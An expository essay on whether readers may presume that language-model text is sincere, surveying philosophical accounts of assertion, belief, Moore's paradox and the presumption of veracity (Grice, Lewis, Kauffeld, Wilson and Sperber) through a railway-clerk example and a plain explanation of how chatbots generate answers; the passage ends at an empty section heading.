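# Whether readers can presume that text from a language model is sincere

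## What sincerity, presumption and belief mean

A statement is sincere when the person who makes it believes it. Someone who asks a stranger for directions normally assumes, without checking, that the stranger believes the answer. Philosophers call this kind of attitude a presumption. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce statements with the same grammar and often the same tone as a person's. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether these systems believe anything. Whether a reader can presume that a chatbot's text is sincere depends partly on what sincerity, presumption and belief involve.

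A traveller might learn that the last train leaves at 23:40 from a station clerk, a timetable on the platform, or a chatbot. It makes sense to ask whether the clerk is sincere, since he might lie so that he can close the ticket office and go home. Nobody asks this about the timetable. It can be out of date or contain a misprint, and the traveller may distrust the company that put it up, but the timetable itself has no beliefs to misreport. The chatbot is harder to classify because it answers the traveller's question as the clerk does, yet there may be no more belief behind its answer than behind the timetable.

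### Assertion and the belief it expresses

Sincerity here is a property of assertions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* describes asserting as the act of claiming that something is the case. A person can say a sentence without asserting it. Someone who says "If the last train leaves at 23:40, we have time for dinner" does not claim that the train leaves at 23:40. An actor who says on stage that the last train leaves at 23:40 plays a character who asserts it, and the audience has no reason to conclude that the actor believes it.

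The philosopher John Searle argues in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* that a person who states something expresses the belief that it is so, just as a person who promises expresses an intention and a person who apologises expresses regret. This holds even when the speaker is insincere and lacks the belief, intention or regret. Searle calls the expressed state the "sincerity condition" of the act. A statement is therefore sincere if the speaker believes what they are saying is true. The clerk who says "23:40" expresses the belief that the last train leaves at 23:40, and he is sincere if he has that belief.

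*Straight talk* (Eriksson, 2009) sets out two accounts of expression that differ on whether someone can express a belief he does not have. On Mitchell Green's account, people can express only states they are actually in, so a smile does not express my happiness unless I am happy. On Wayne Davis's weaker account, to express a belief is to do something with the intention of indicating it. An act indicates a belief if a causal or statistical link between the two gives an observer reason to expect the belief. On this account, the clerk's words give the traveller a reason, though not a conclusive one, to think that he believes them. Eriksson adds that a plain declarative sentence may indicate belief largely by convention, whether or not the speaker intends it to. Readers who have learned this convention from human speakers may apply it to any sentence of that form from a chatbot, even one that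 no belief produced.

### Sincerity, truth and competence

A sincere statement can be false and an insincere one can be true. All four combinations are possible for the clerk who says "23:40".

| | The last train does leave at 23:40 | The last train leaves at 23:10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Sincere** | The clerk believes 23:40 and is right. | The clerk remembers last year's timetable and repeats it in good faith. |
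| **Insincere** | The clerk has misread the timetable and believes 23:10. He says 23:40 to make the traveller miss the train, and so gives the right time by accident. | The clerk knows that the train leaves at 23:10 and says 23:40 to make the traveller miss it. |

Philosophers disagree about whether an accidental truth can be a lie. In Eriksson's example, Jane believes that Bush is still the American president. Hoping to deceive John, she tells him that it is Obama, which is true. Eriksson thinks that Jane is insincere but has not lied, because she tried to lie and failed. Marsili (2017), in a doctoral thesis, defines a lie as an insincere assertion, and on that definition Jane's remark would seem to be a lie. Both judge insincerity by what the speaker believes, regardless of the facts.

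The clerk who still believes last year's timetable fails differently, because he lacks competence, the tendency to have true beliefs on the matter in question. A traveller who relies on the clerk's word needs him to be sincere, so that he says what he believes, and competent, so that his beliefs about the trains are likely to be true. If he lacks either, the traveller may be stranded.

A timetable can be accurate without having beliefs, because its accuracy comes from planners and printers. *Belief and Assertion*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion, mentions the limiting case of an oracle who reliably speaks the truth without having to believe it. Someone who consulted such an oracle would be no worse off for its lack of sincerity, but would need some other reason to rely on it, such as a record of its past answers.

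A speaker can be sincere in this sense without being fully honest. Eriksson retells the story of Saint Athanasius, whose persecutors rowed past him on a river and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he replied. He believed this, but he said it so that they would draw the wrong conclusion. Similarly, the clerk can sincerely and correctly tell the traveller that the last train leaves at 23:40, but leave out that it does not stop where the traveller wants to go.

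Some philosophers reject this definition. Eriksson describes a man, Michael, who says he likes cherries and wrongly believes that he does. Many people would call him sincere, although he lacks the liking he expresses. D. H. Mellor and Michael Ridge therefore tie sincerity to what speakers believe about their own states of mind, while Bernard Williams finds its most basic form in spontaneity, a lack of inhibition about what one says. These differences matter little when a clerk states a train time. They could matter more for a machine, since Mellor and Ridge's view requires beliefs about one's own beliefs. Eriksson concedes that, on this view, very young children may not be able to speak sincerely. Searle's condition requires less. A speaker that failed it would also fail the stricter test, unless it was mistaken about its own state of mind, as Michael is.

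### Moore's paradox

If the clerk said, "The train leaves at 23:40, but I don't believe it," the traveller would be confused. The philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to such sentences in 1942. *Moorean Absurdities and the Nature of Assertion* (Williams, 1996) quotes his example, "I went to the pictures last Tuesday but I don't believe that I did."

The puzzle is that the sentence is absurd but does not contradict itself. The train can leave at 23:40 even if the clerk doesn't believe it will, and a colleague could sensibly say, "The train leaves at 23:40, but he doesn't believe it." The clerk could also say next week that the train left at 23:40 and that he had not believed it would. The absurdity arises only when a speaker asserts the sentence about himself in the present. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which put sentences of this kind to twelve language models,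 illustrates the point with a pupil named Robin, who reads "It is raining" aloud from a worksheet and adds that she doesn't believe it. Her remark makes sense because reading a line aloud does not commit her to it.

Moore's explanation was that a speaker who asserts something implies that he believes it, so the clerk's first clause implies a belief that his second clause denies. Jaakko Hintikka argued instead that nobody could consistently even believe the whole sentence. His argument assumes that whoever believes something also believes that he believes it, which is controversial. A third tradition, which goes back to Wittgenstein, treats "I believe it is raining" as a guarded assertion that it is raining, so the speaker in effect asserts both that it is raining and that it is not.

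All three explanations center on belief, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "It is raining but I have no evidence that it is raining" sounds odd in much the same way without mentioning belief. In both this sentence and Moore's, the second half may simply cancel the first half's value as information. Philosophers also dispute whether the rule behind assertion requires belief, justification, truth or knowledge. Moore's paradox is therefore strong evidence that a person who asserts something claims some epistemic standing, such as belief or knowledge, and weaker evidence that this standing is exactly belief.

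A timetable with the line "The last train leaves at 23:40, but this timetable does not believe it" would be a joke by the printer. The two halves do not clash, because no reader takes the first half to express a belief of the timetable's. If a chatbot gave the departure time and added that it did not believe it, the reader would probably be disturbed. That reaction would be evidence that people read chatbot text as assertion, but it would not show whether the text expresses any belief.

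### Presumptions and defeaters

The usual definition of a presumption comes from the nineteenth-century writer on rhetoric Richard Whately. *On the Normativity of Presumptions* (2022) quotes him as saying that it "must stand good until some sufficient reason is adduced against it". The most familiar example is the presumption of innocence. Crummey (2025), in *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics*, describes legal presumptions as practical instructions to a court on how to proceed unless and until someone meets a particular burden of evidence. A court that presumes a defendant innocent has settled who must prove what, without having found out whether she is innocent. *A theory of presumption for everyday argumentation* similarly describes presumptions in ordinary argument as shifting the burden of proof from one party in a dialogue to another.

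The traveller who presumes that the clerk is sincere acts on the clerk's word without first studying the honesty of railway staff. Anyone who thinks this unwise has to give him a reason. Such a reason is called a defeater, and it removes the right to go on presuming or believing something. If the traveller overhears the clerk boast that he likes sending tourists to an empty platform, he can no longer presume sincerity. If he learns that the clerk started work this morning, he may still think the clerk sincere but should doubt his competence. If the departure board shows 23:10, he has reason to doubt the time the clerk gave him, but not the clerk's good faith.

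A presumption can also fail to arise. The traveller, for example, never had a presumption that the timetable was sincere, so there was none to defeat. Someone reading a chatbot's answer may start with a presumption of sincerity that some fact about language models then defeats, or may never have had a right to one. In the second case, evidence that the chatbot's answers are mostly correct would not create the presumption, but it could give the reader a separate reason to rely on them, as with the oracle.

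### A minimal definition of belief

Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than people do in everyday speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes it as roughly the attitude we have whenever we take something to be the case, and Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025) similarly describes it as the attitude of regarding something as true. A belief need not involve doubt, solemnity or conscious thought. A clerk can believe that the last train leaves at 23:40 while eating his lunch and thinking about football.

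Theories differ on what a belief is. Representationalists hold that a believer has something in the mind that stands for the fact and is ready for use in reasoning. Dispositionalists hold that believing something consists in tending to act, speak and feel in certain ways. Functionalists define a belief by its typical causes and effects. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs and desires to it captures patterns in its behaviour that are hard to predict in other ways. Dennett accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would have beliefs by this standard.

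A working definition can take something from each: a belief is a state that represents something as true, is fairly stable, and guides both speech and action. The clerk's belief about the last train meets this definition. He will give the same time tomorrow, to his sister as well as to customers. On nights when he takes the last train himself, he leaves the pub at 23:25, and he would be surprised to find the platform dark when he got there. If he told one customer 23:40 and the next 23:10, without noticing the difference or learning anything in between, it would be hard to say he had any belief about the exact time. The definition does not mention brains or consciousness, so it does not rule out machines in advance.

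### How a language model produces a sentence

Developers build a chatbot in stages. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describes the first stage, pre-training, as training in prediction. The model receives the beginning of a document, such as a book, a news article, computer code or a forum conversation, and training adjusts it to predict better what comes next. Predicting well requires more than a knowledge of grammar. To continue the worked solution of 347 × 28, a model has to have learned some of the method of multiplication. To continue a forum discussion, it has to reproduce the views, aims and habits of the participants.

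The people who wrote the training documents disagree with one another. The documents may include a railway's current timetable, a years-old complaint about a last train at 23:10, and a novel in which the hero runs for the 23:55. Pre-training makes the model better at predicting all of these texts, whether they are correct, mistaken or invented. A model that has only been pre-trained will continue a forum thread full of errors with further plausible errors, which counts as good prediction.

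The second stage is post-training, which shapes the model into an assistant. Developers give it dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust it so that the Assistant's replies are closer to what the developers want. Marks and colleagues say that Anthropic reinforces helpful, accurate and thoughtful replies and discourages inaccurate or harmful ones. This pushes the model somewhat towards truth, which prediction alone does not do. But it depends on someone's judgement of the replies, so a reply that gives a false train time can be judged helpful if no one recognises the error.

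When the traveller types his question, the system produces the reply by sampling. It computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Suppose that after "The last train leaves at" the model in effect assigns 70 per cent to 23:40, 20 per cent to 23:10 and 10 per cent to 23:55. Of a hundred travellers who ask the same question, about thirty will read a time other than 23:40. An operator can set the system to take the most probable continuation every time, which makes the replies more uniform but does not change the model's underlying probabilities. A chatbot with access to the railway's data could copy the time from there, and its answer would then be closer to the timetable's.

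The reader does not see this spread. A clerk who was 70 per cent sure would probably say "I think it's 23:40." *Truth for Believable AI* (2026) points out that a language model instead uses the same fluent, unhedged wording whether or not it can answer the question, so readers cannot tell knowledge from guesswork by the wording. The paper cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues that the usual tests encourage this, because a test that counts only correct answers rewards a confident guess over "I don't know".

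### Why the question is open

A language model may have beliefs even though it was trained to predict text. Predicting text about trains well requires information about trains, and the model may hold that information in a form that marks some of it as true. Variation between its answers doesn't settle whether it has beliefs, because the variation could reflect something like a person's uncertainty or be left over from many authors who each wrote with conviction about a different year. Fluent, definite prose is equally poor evidence that the model has beliefs, since pre-training teaches it to write that way even when imitating people who are wrong.

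Another difficulty is whose belief it would be. Marks and colleagues distinguish the underlying model from the Assistant, which they regard as something like a character in a story that the model generates. They consider it "fraught" to attribute beliefs to the model itself and sensible to attribute them to the character, though they are unsure how complete their account is. But a novelist can give a fictional clerk any belief about the last train, and a reader would be foolish to plan a journey around it. The Assistant's beliefs would help the traveller only if they affected its behaviour in some of the ways that the real clerk's belief affects his, so that the chatbot still answered 23:40 when the traveller rephrased the question and used the same time when booking a taxi to meet the train. Researchers can test for both, and they can also search inside the model for a state that represents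 the time as true.

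## Why pragmatics asks for a basis for presuming sincerity

The traveller runs no such tests on the station clerk. He hears "23:40" and presumes that the clerk believes it. This presumption also matters in pragmatics, the study of how people use language to communicate, because hearers need it to work out what a speaker means as well as to decide whether to believe him. The philosopher Paul Grice raised the question of its basis in lectures at Harvard in 1967. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) considered three possible answers, none of which fully satisfied him.

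### The maxim of Quality

Grice wanted to explain how people convey more than they say. In his example, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and another person replies that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The person replying has not said that the friend is likely to steal, but may well have suggested it. Grice called such a suggestion an implicature.

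Grice thought hearers can pick up implicatures because conversation is normally a joint effort. His Cooperative Principle is that speakers contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that point. More specific maxims go with it. Quantity is to give enough information and not too much, Relation is to be relevant, and Manner is to be clear. Quality contains two rules: "Do not say what you believe to be false" and "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence." Grice compared Quality to what a cook expects of a helper. A cook who needs sugar for a cake doesn't expect to be handed salt, and a cook who needs a spoon doesn't expect a trick spoon made of rubber.

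The first rule of Quality is weaker than a rule of sincerity, because it requires only that a speaker not believe his statement is false, while sincerity requires him to believe it is true. A clerk who has no idea when the last train leaves, and says "23:40" because it sounds plausible, does not believe his answer is false, so he breaks only the second rule. He is still not sincere, since he does not believe the train leaves at 23:40.

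Grice suspected that the maxim of Quality does not belong on the same list as the other maxims. We judge a long-winded speaker more mildly than one who says what he believes to be false. Grice wrote that one might even feel that the other maxims apply only if we assume the speaker is following the first rule of Quality, which is not to say what you believe to be false. He kept Quality on the list because it seemed to help generate implicatures much as the others do. Twenty years later he put the point more strongly, writing that false information "is not an inferior kind of information; it just is not information" (quoted in Wilson and Sperber, 2002, *Truthfulness and Relevance*).

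Suppose the traveller reaches the counter at 23:15 and asks, "Can I still get home tonight?" The clerk replies, "The last train leaves at 23:40." The clerk has stated a departure time, and the traveller takes this to mean "yes". The traveller could defend this inference by saying that the departure time answers his question only if the train goes to his town and he can still catch it. The clerk is presumably trying to answer the question and presumably means what he says, so the clerk must think that the train will get the traveller home.

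Now suppose the traveller discovers that this clerk calls out whatever time comes into his head. The clerk would have given the same reply whatever he thought about the trains, so the traveller can no longer infer either the departure time or the implied "yes" from it. He can read the time on the platform timetable, but the clerk's "yes" isn't printed there, so he will have to look up the stops himself.

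To draw the inference, the traveller must presume that the clerk is sincere, but the clerk need not be. A clerk who wants the traveller to miss his train can say "The last train leaves at 23:40" so that the traveller will conclude that he has time for a coffee. Grice described this as quietly violating a maxim. He distinguished it from opting out, in which a speaker tells the hearer to stop presuming that he will cooperate, for example by saying that his lips are sealed.

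### Grice's three answers

Grice asked what basis we have for assuming that people will generally follow the maxims when there are no signs to the contrary, which he called a "fundamental question". His first answer, which he called dull but adequate at a certain level, was that people do in fact behave this way. They learned to as children and have kept the habit. He added that departing from it radically would take a good deal of effort, since it is much easier, for example, to tell the truth than to invent lies.

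This gives the traveller some reason to believe the clerk, since most people who answer such questions are not lying. (Experiments on lying examine how often people lie.) But Grice's point about effort applies only to a speaker who already has a belief to report. If the clerk doesn't know when the last train leaves, guessing is easier than looking it up.

Grice did not deny these facts, but called himself "enough of a rationalist" to want a basis that underlies them. He hoped to show that most of us follow the maxims, and also that doing so is reasonable and that we should not abandon them.

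For a time, he was attracted to his second answer, that talking to someone may be like entering a contract. If you walk past while I am struggling with my broken-down car, I may have some expectation that you will help. Once you join me under the bonnet, I expect much more. We now share the immediate aim of fixing the car, even if each of us secretly plans to drive off and leave the other behind. Our actions have to fit together, and we understand that neither of us will leave until we both agree to stop. Conversation often has the same features. On this view, a clerk who starts answering the traveller's question has entered a similar arrangement.

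Grice gave up this answer because too many exchanges, such as quarrels and letter writing, do not fit it well. Two people in a quarrel may have no common aim beyond continuing it, and a letter writer does not have to fit each sentence to a reply. He also felt that someone who talks irrelevantly or obscurely mainly lets down himself rather than his audience. That seems right for a rambling speaker, but much less so for a liar. A traveller deceived by the clerk will think the clerk has wronged him, so the contract may fit Quality better than it fits the maxims against irrelevance and obscurity.

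Grice's third answer appeals to what people want from conversation, which is to give and receive information and to influence and be influenced by others. Anyone who cares about these goals must have an interest, in suitable circumstances, in taking part in conversations that will be worthwhile only if the participants generally follow the maxims. Grice hoped to show from this that following the maxims is rational. He was uncertain whether he could, and thought he would first have to be much clearer about relevance.

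This argument has a gap even if relevance poses no problem. A person can have a strong interest in people generally telling the truth and still gain from telling a lie. The clerk relies on other people's honesty when he buys his lunch or asks his doctor about a rash. But he can still send one traveller away with a false time and get home early, and his lie won't make doctors less honest. The shared goals of conversation therefore don't always give a speaker sufficient reason to follow the maxims, even though they give everyone a reason to want them followed.

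### Lewis's convention of truthfulness and trust

In "Languages and Language" (1975), which Wilson and Sperber quote at length, the philosopher David Lewis argued that a population uses a language by maintaining a convention of truthfulness and trust in it. People are truthful in English when they try never to utter an English sentence that is not true, and so avoid sentences they do not believe. They are trusting in English when they expect others to do the same and tend to believe what others say.

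According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is a convention because everyone in the community is truthful and trusting in the language and believes that the others are, and that belief gives each of them a reason to be so too. The clerk says "23:40" when he means 23:40 because he expects the traveller to take it that way, and the traveller does because he expects clerks to speak like this.

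Lewis thought that being truthful in a particular language was a convention, but that truthfulness as such was not. A convention needs an alternative that would have served as well if everyone had adopted it, such as driving on the left instead of the right. English speakers could have been truthful in some other language. But no alternative to truthfulness itself would be better so long as everyone conformed to it, and Lewis regarded it as a regularity and a moral obligation.

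Speakers keep to such a convention because it suits them. Amadae, in a paper on post-truth politics, explains that for Lewis and the game theorists who followed him, people signal truthfully when their interests align, and deceive when their motives are mixed and they calculate that false information will serve them better. The clerk and the traveller ordinarily both benefit if the traveller catches his train and leaves the counter. If the clerk wants to shut the office early, their interests diverge, and the convention gives the traveller less reason to trust him. The convention even helps the clerk to lie, since he could not deceive anyone who did not trust English sentences.

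Lewis considered the suggestion that among decent people truthfulness is really a social contract. UC Santa Cruz's *Philosophy 190* (2014), a course assignment, quotes his reply that it can be "a social contract and a convention as well". If so, a decent clerk is obliged to be truthful even when lying would serve him better. That obligation resembles the quasi-contract Grice had considered, and it is the part of Lewis's view that would protect the traveller in such a case.

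### Presumptions that speakers and hearers share

Bach and Harnish, in *Linguistic Communication and Speech Acts*, recast Grice's maxims as presumptions. A very general one, the communicative presumption, is the mutual belief in a linguistic community that whenever one member says something to another, he does so with some recognisable intention, such as to state, ask or promise something. A hearer who thinks the speaker is merely reciting a speech has no reason to look for such an intention. Even when the presumption holds, it establishes only that the speaker is doing something with his words, and the hearer must use the words and the situation to work out what.

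Bach and Harnish put sincerity on a separate list, which they call conversational presumptions. They define it as the presumption that "the speaker has the attitudes he expresses". For a statement, that attitude is belief. This is stricter than Grice's first rule of Quality, which the clerk who picks a plausible time follows without having the belief he expresses. Bach and Harnish also distinguish sincerity from Quality, which for them covers the presumptions that the speaker tries to make his statement true and has adequate evidence for it.

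A belief is mutual, in their sense, when both people have it, each believes the other has it, and each believes the other believes that he has it. Mutual belief explains how the clerk can answer "yes" by giving a departure time. He expects the traveller to presume he is sincere and relevant, and the traveller knows he expects this.

People can share a presumption that has no good basis. Everyone in a small town might mutually believe that railway clerks never lie, even if the clerks often do. The townspeople would understand the clerks' hints, but they would often miss their trains because the hints were false. Bach and Harnish describe what speakers and hearers rely on, but leave it to others to show that this reliance is justified.

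Their account also separates successful communication from sincerity. A speaker communicates successfully if the hearer identifies the attitude he expresses, whether or not he has it, so a clerk who lies can still communicate successfully. Witek (2019), in *Illocution and accommodation in the functioning of presumptions*, borrows Lewiński's term "framework presumptions" for principles without which meaningful communication would be impossible. The communicative presumption is a plausible candidate. An exchange can be insincere and still intelligible, although people would have little reason to listen if most exchanges were insincere.

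### Talk in which nobody vouches for anything

All the bases so far treat conversation as something people do together for mutual benefit. Moldovan's *Presumptions in Communication* (2016) collects cases in which conversation isn't like this.

The clearest example of speech that listeners should not presume sincere comes from Jean Goodwin, who studied argument in Anglo-American courtrooms. When a barrister tells a jury that her client was at home all evening, the jury should not conclude that she believes it. Under a rule Goodwin calls "Nonvouching", they should presume that the advocate will not make explicit what she herself believes. If a lawyer starts telling the jury what she personally thinks, the judge cautions her. Goodwin adds a second presumption, "Zealous Argument", that the advocate will make the best case she can for her position. This lets the jury draw inferences whether or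 not the barrister is sincere. If she never mentions an alibi, for example, they may suspect that there was none worth mentioning.

Fred Kauffeld, a theorist of argumentation, describes two other kinds of talk that he regards as plainly uncooperative. One is coerced talk, such as interrogation under threat or torture. The prisoner has accepted no purpose for the conversation, and everyone present knows she has no interest in being sincere. The other is bureaucratic talk, in which an official follows the regulations and doesn't care what the person in front of him is trying to achieve. The official may well believe what he says, so this case counts more against Grice's assumption that speakers share a purpose than against the presumption that they are sincere.

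Michael Gilbert's example is closer to the traveller's situation. He claims that in Mexican culture the rule against being rude to a stranger outranks Quality, so when it would be rude not to answer a question, people will give some answer even without good evidence for it. This is a sweeping claim about a whole country, but most travellers have met someone, somewhere, who sent them the wrong way rather than admit that he didn't know.

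Goodwin concludes that no foundational presumption, such as the Cooperative Principle, covers all talk. She would ask instead how people in a given exchange come to recognise which presumptions apply to them. Moldovan agrees, and regards Grice's account as correct for conversations that are cooperative. On this view, the traveller is entitled to presume sincerity partly because of the setting. He knows that the railway has put the clerk at the enquiry counter to answer questions, not to argue its case to a jury.

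### Presuming that people would rather not be blamed

If presumptions vary with the setting, it helps to know what makes something a presumption. Edna Ullmann-Margalit (1983) thought the ordinary use of the word would be of little help to philosophers and looked to the law for guidance. Kauffeld (2002), in *The Ordinary Practice Of Presuming And Presumption With Special Attention To Veracity*, lists her among those who justify presumptions by weighing the risk of error and asking which errors are acceptable. A court that presumes innocence, for example, would rather acquit a guilty person than convict an innocent one.

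The traveller could weigh his own errors in the same way. Doubting an honest clerk would waste a few minutes and offend someone, while believing a dishonest one may leave him on a bench overnight. The balance between these errors depends on how cold the night is and how easily he can check the departure board, not directly on anything in the clerk's mind. This kind of justification can establish whether relying on the clerk is prudent, but it doesn't show that the clerk has given the traveller any right to rely on him.

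Kauffeld thinks that this leaves out what distinguishes a presumption from an assumption. We describe assumptions as safe or risky, and presumptions as weighty or strong. I assume something when I think nothing in the circumstances is likely to make it false. If I am wrong, I have mainly myself to blame. When I presume something, I take it to be someone else's job to make it true, and I can complain if they don't. Risk and probability can support an assumption equally well, so they cannot be what makes something a presumption.

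He also denies that every presumption shifts the burden of proof the way legal presumptions do. If Smith says he will be home by seven, we ordinarily presume that he is making a reasonable effort to speak the truth. But if his wife replies, "No, you won't," she is not obliged to prove it. She can say that she knows what she is talking about, without arguing further.

Kauffeld defines presuming something as taking it to be so on the grounds that someone will have made it so rather than risk criticism, regret, loss of esteem or punishment for failing to. For example, a teacher presumes that her students will hand in their papers on time because she docks late papers a full letter grade. Kauffeld calls all these consequences "resentment". The term includes the speaker's own regret, and it applies even if nobody becomes upset, as long as it is the kind of act that could make people feel wronged.

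As evidence, Kauffeld imagines someone saying that Smith knows nobody will mind if he is late, and that he will feel no regret himself, "so I presume that he will arrive on time". The remark sounds ironic. Kauffeld argues that we cannot seriously speak of presuming where there is no prospect of blame.

He then distinguishes standing presumptions from special ones. We have a standing presumption that most adults will look after themselves, because other people tend to look down on those who don't. No one has to do anything to establish it. But a stranger who wants to borrow something valuable needs to give the owner a particular reason to presume that he will return it. By leaving a deposit, for example, the stranger deliberately creates a special presumption in his own favour.

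Kauffeld counts the presumption of veracity as special in this sense. A person who seriously and openly says something takes responsibility for its truthfulness, and so puts his reputation at risk. Suppose Jones tells his friends that a game starts at seven. They can presume that he has taken proper care to be truthful, since they would blame him if he hadn't, and so they can also presume that the game starts then. Proper care involves more than sincerity. For example, a clerk who sincerely repeats last year's timetable without checking it has not taken proper care. Someone who accuses another person takes on the further obligation to support the accusation with arguments.

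This account handles the awkward cases better than the Cooperative Principle. The clerk and the traveller don't need to share a goal, and may dislike each other, as people in a quarrel do. The account requires only that the clerk has vouched for what he said and cares about his reputation. The barrister has not vouched for her client's alibi, so nobody will blame her in the same way if it turns out to be false.

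### The inference in numbered steps

Moldovan rebuilds Kauffeld's account as an argument. Kauffeld had written that the agent will do a thing rather than risk resentment for not doing it. Derek Allen objected that this already states that the agent will do it, so an argument with that premise assumes what it sets out to prove. Moldovan avoids the circle by replacing the premise with a conditional. Applied to the clerk's sincerity, his version reads:

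1. The clerk has an obligation, or some other commitment, to say what he believes.
2. If he has such an obligation or commitment, he risks regret or resentment for not keeping it.
3. If he risks regret or resentment for not keeping it, he will keep it.
4. Therefore, the clerk says what he believes.

The conclusion follows deductively, which seems to create a new difficulty. A presumption should give way to contrary evidence, but adding information to a valid argument can't make it invalid. David Godden and Douglas Walton raised this objection to Kauffeld with the example of a soldier whose duty is to raise the flag at dawn but who tends to oversleep. His duty stays the same however often he oversleeps, so if the presumption rests on the duty, we would have to keep presuming that he will raise the flag, no matter what we learn about his habits.

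Kauffeld was willing to accept much of this, but replied that we might still be entitled to presume that the soldier will raise the flag, even with good evidence that he won't, because a presumption is not a prediction. A teacher can tell her class that she presumes they will all hand in their papers on time, knowing that several never do.

This is partly right, because the teacher is telling the class what she is entitled to demand. But a traveller deciding whether to wait for a train needs to know what the clerk actually believes, and the right to complain afterwards doesn't tell him that. Moldovan doubts that we could still presume the soldier has raised the flag once dawn has passed and we know he hasn't.

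He answers the objection by looking at the premises. The argument stays valid, but nobody is entitled to its conclusion once a premise loses its support. If the soldier never received the order, or someone has stolen the flags, he has no obligation and the first premise fails. If he has the order and the flag, and announces at dawn that he will stay in bed until noon, he still has the obligation and risks punishment, but the third premise fails because the risk plainly isn't enough to make him act.

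Kauffeld's remark about Smith suggests that the second premise can also fail, though Moldovan regards it as unproblematic. A person can have a commitment and know that nobody, including himself, will mind if he breaks it. With this case included, defeaters fall into three groups.

| Premise the defeater removes | The soldier | The clerk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. He has a commitment | The order to raise the flag never reached him. | He is reading out a departure time to test the loudspeaker. |
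| 2. Breaking it would bring regret or resentment | He has his orders, but neither he nor anyone else would mind a bare flagpole. | It is his last shift, nobody will trace a complaint to him, and lying to strangers does not trouble his conscience. |
| 3. That risk will move him | He knows he will be punished and says he is staying in bed. | He boasts that he likes sending tourists to an empty platform, whatever they call him afterwards. |

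Real evidence is often less clear than this. Evidence that a soldier oversleeps one morning in ten weakens the third premise without removing it. Moldovan says he doesn't know how strong the evidence has to be before the presumption lapses.

Like Grice's first answer, the third premise is a claim about how people behave, and it is false of some people. But Kauffeld's claim is narrower. Grice's was that people habitually tell the truth, while Kauffeld's is that people who have put their names to something usually try to avoid blame for it. This gives the traveller more to go on, because he can ask whether this clerk is likely to be found out and would care if he were. The presumption is weakest when the clerk thinks nobody will ever discover a lie, because then only his conscience gives him a reason to be truthful.

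### Whether hearers expect literal truth

Wilson and Sperber argue that hearers don't expect what people say to be literally true. If so, there is no such expectation for Grice to explain with a maxim or Lewis with a convention. Someone who says "The lecture starts at five o'clock" has usually said something false, since lectures rarely start exactly on time. Someone who says "Holland is flat" has ignored its hills, and someone who says "I must run to the bank" may intend only to walk fast. Nobody feels deceived by these remarks, and most hearers don't notice that they aren't literally true. The remarks therefore can't work the way metaphors do on Grice's account, where the speaker breaks his maxim of Quality so blatantly that the hearer looks for another meaning.

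Lewis proposed instead that hearers expect approximate truth, to whatever standard of precision the occasion sets. Wilson and Sperber reply that hearers often tolerate error in only one direction. If someone tells me that a lecture starts at five, I won't mind if it starts at ten past, but I will mind if it started at ten to, because I'll have missed the beginning. The reverse is true of when it ends. A standard that allowed ten minutes either way would treat early and late alike.

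Wilson and Sperber explain the difference by how the hearer can use the answer. On their theory, hearers expect every utterance to be relevant, meaning roughly that it will give them some real knowledge worth the effort of processing it. "The lecture starts at five" lets a student work out when to leave the library. She could also conclude that the lecture will have begun by 5:01, but she has no use for that conclusion and doesn't draw it.

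Sperber, van der Henst and Carles (2002), in *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time*, support this with three experiments. As Wilson and Sperber describe the research, experimenters asked strangers in public places for the time. People gave the exact minute or rounded to the nearest five depending on how useful they thought precision would be. Even some people with digital watches rounded, although reading out the digits would have been easier. They made a small effort to give a less accurate answer that the other person could take in more easily.

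These results count against a strict rule of literal truth, but they leave most of the presumption of sincerity intact. Wilson and Sperber accept that hearers expect what a speaker communicates to inform them, not mislead them. The stranger who says "quarter past" at 15:13 believes what he means to convey, that it is about quarter past three. So the traveller should presume that the clerk believes what he means, which may be looser than the literal meaning of his words.

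Wilson and Sperber also regard any expectation of truthfulness as a by-product of the expectation of relevance. Lewis had claimed the opposite, that helpfulness and relevance result from truthfulness and trust together with general facts about people's purposes. Wilson and Sperber complain that he never explained how.

They also raise a problem about what Grice meant by "saying" something. If saying means only expressing a thought, the speaker of a metaphor breaks the rule against saying what one believes false, and no implicature can undo the breach. If it means asserting, the rule seems to add nothing, because asserting something already commits the speaker to its truth. The second reading suits Kauffeld because it traces the presumption to the speaker's act of committing himself, which makes a separate maxim of truthfulness unnecessary.

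### What each basis requires of a speaker

The proposed bases ask for different things, and an ordinary clerk at an enquiry counter happens to supply nearly all of them.

- Grice's habit requires a speaker who learned to tell the truth and still does so by default, and who has a belief to report, since otherwise inventing an answer may be the easier course.
- The quasi-contract needs someone who has joined in a common task and understands that he may not abandon or sabotage it without notice.
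- For Grice's third basis, the speaker must care about the goals of conversation, such as exchanging information, and care enough to keep to the maxims when a lie would pay.
- Lewis's convention requires a member of a language community who has beliefs about what is true, expects others to be truthful and trusting, and shares enough of the hearer's interests to have a reason to be truthful too. If truthfulness is also a social contract, he has an obligation as well.
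- Bach and Harnish need a speaker with recognisable intentions, who knows that hearers will presume him sincere and knows that they know it.
- Goodwin's approach looks to the speaker's role. He must occupy one whose rules call for him to say what he believes, as an enquiry clerk does and an advocate does not.
- Ullmann-Margalit's weighing of errors requires nothing of the speaker's mind. It asks the hearer what he stands to lose by wrongly trusting or wrongly doubting.
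- On Kauffeld's account, the speaker must be able to take responsibility for what he says, be open to blame or regret if he breaks faith, and be the kind of agent whom that prospect moves.
- Wilson and Sperber require a speaker who has some idea of what the hearer will conclude from his words, and who chooses them so that the conclusions that matter are true.

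## When a hearer may believe what is said

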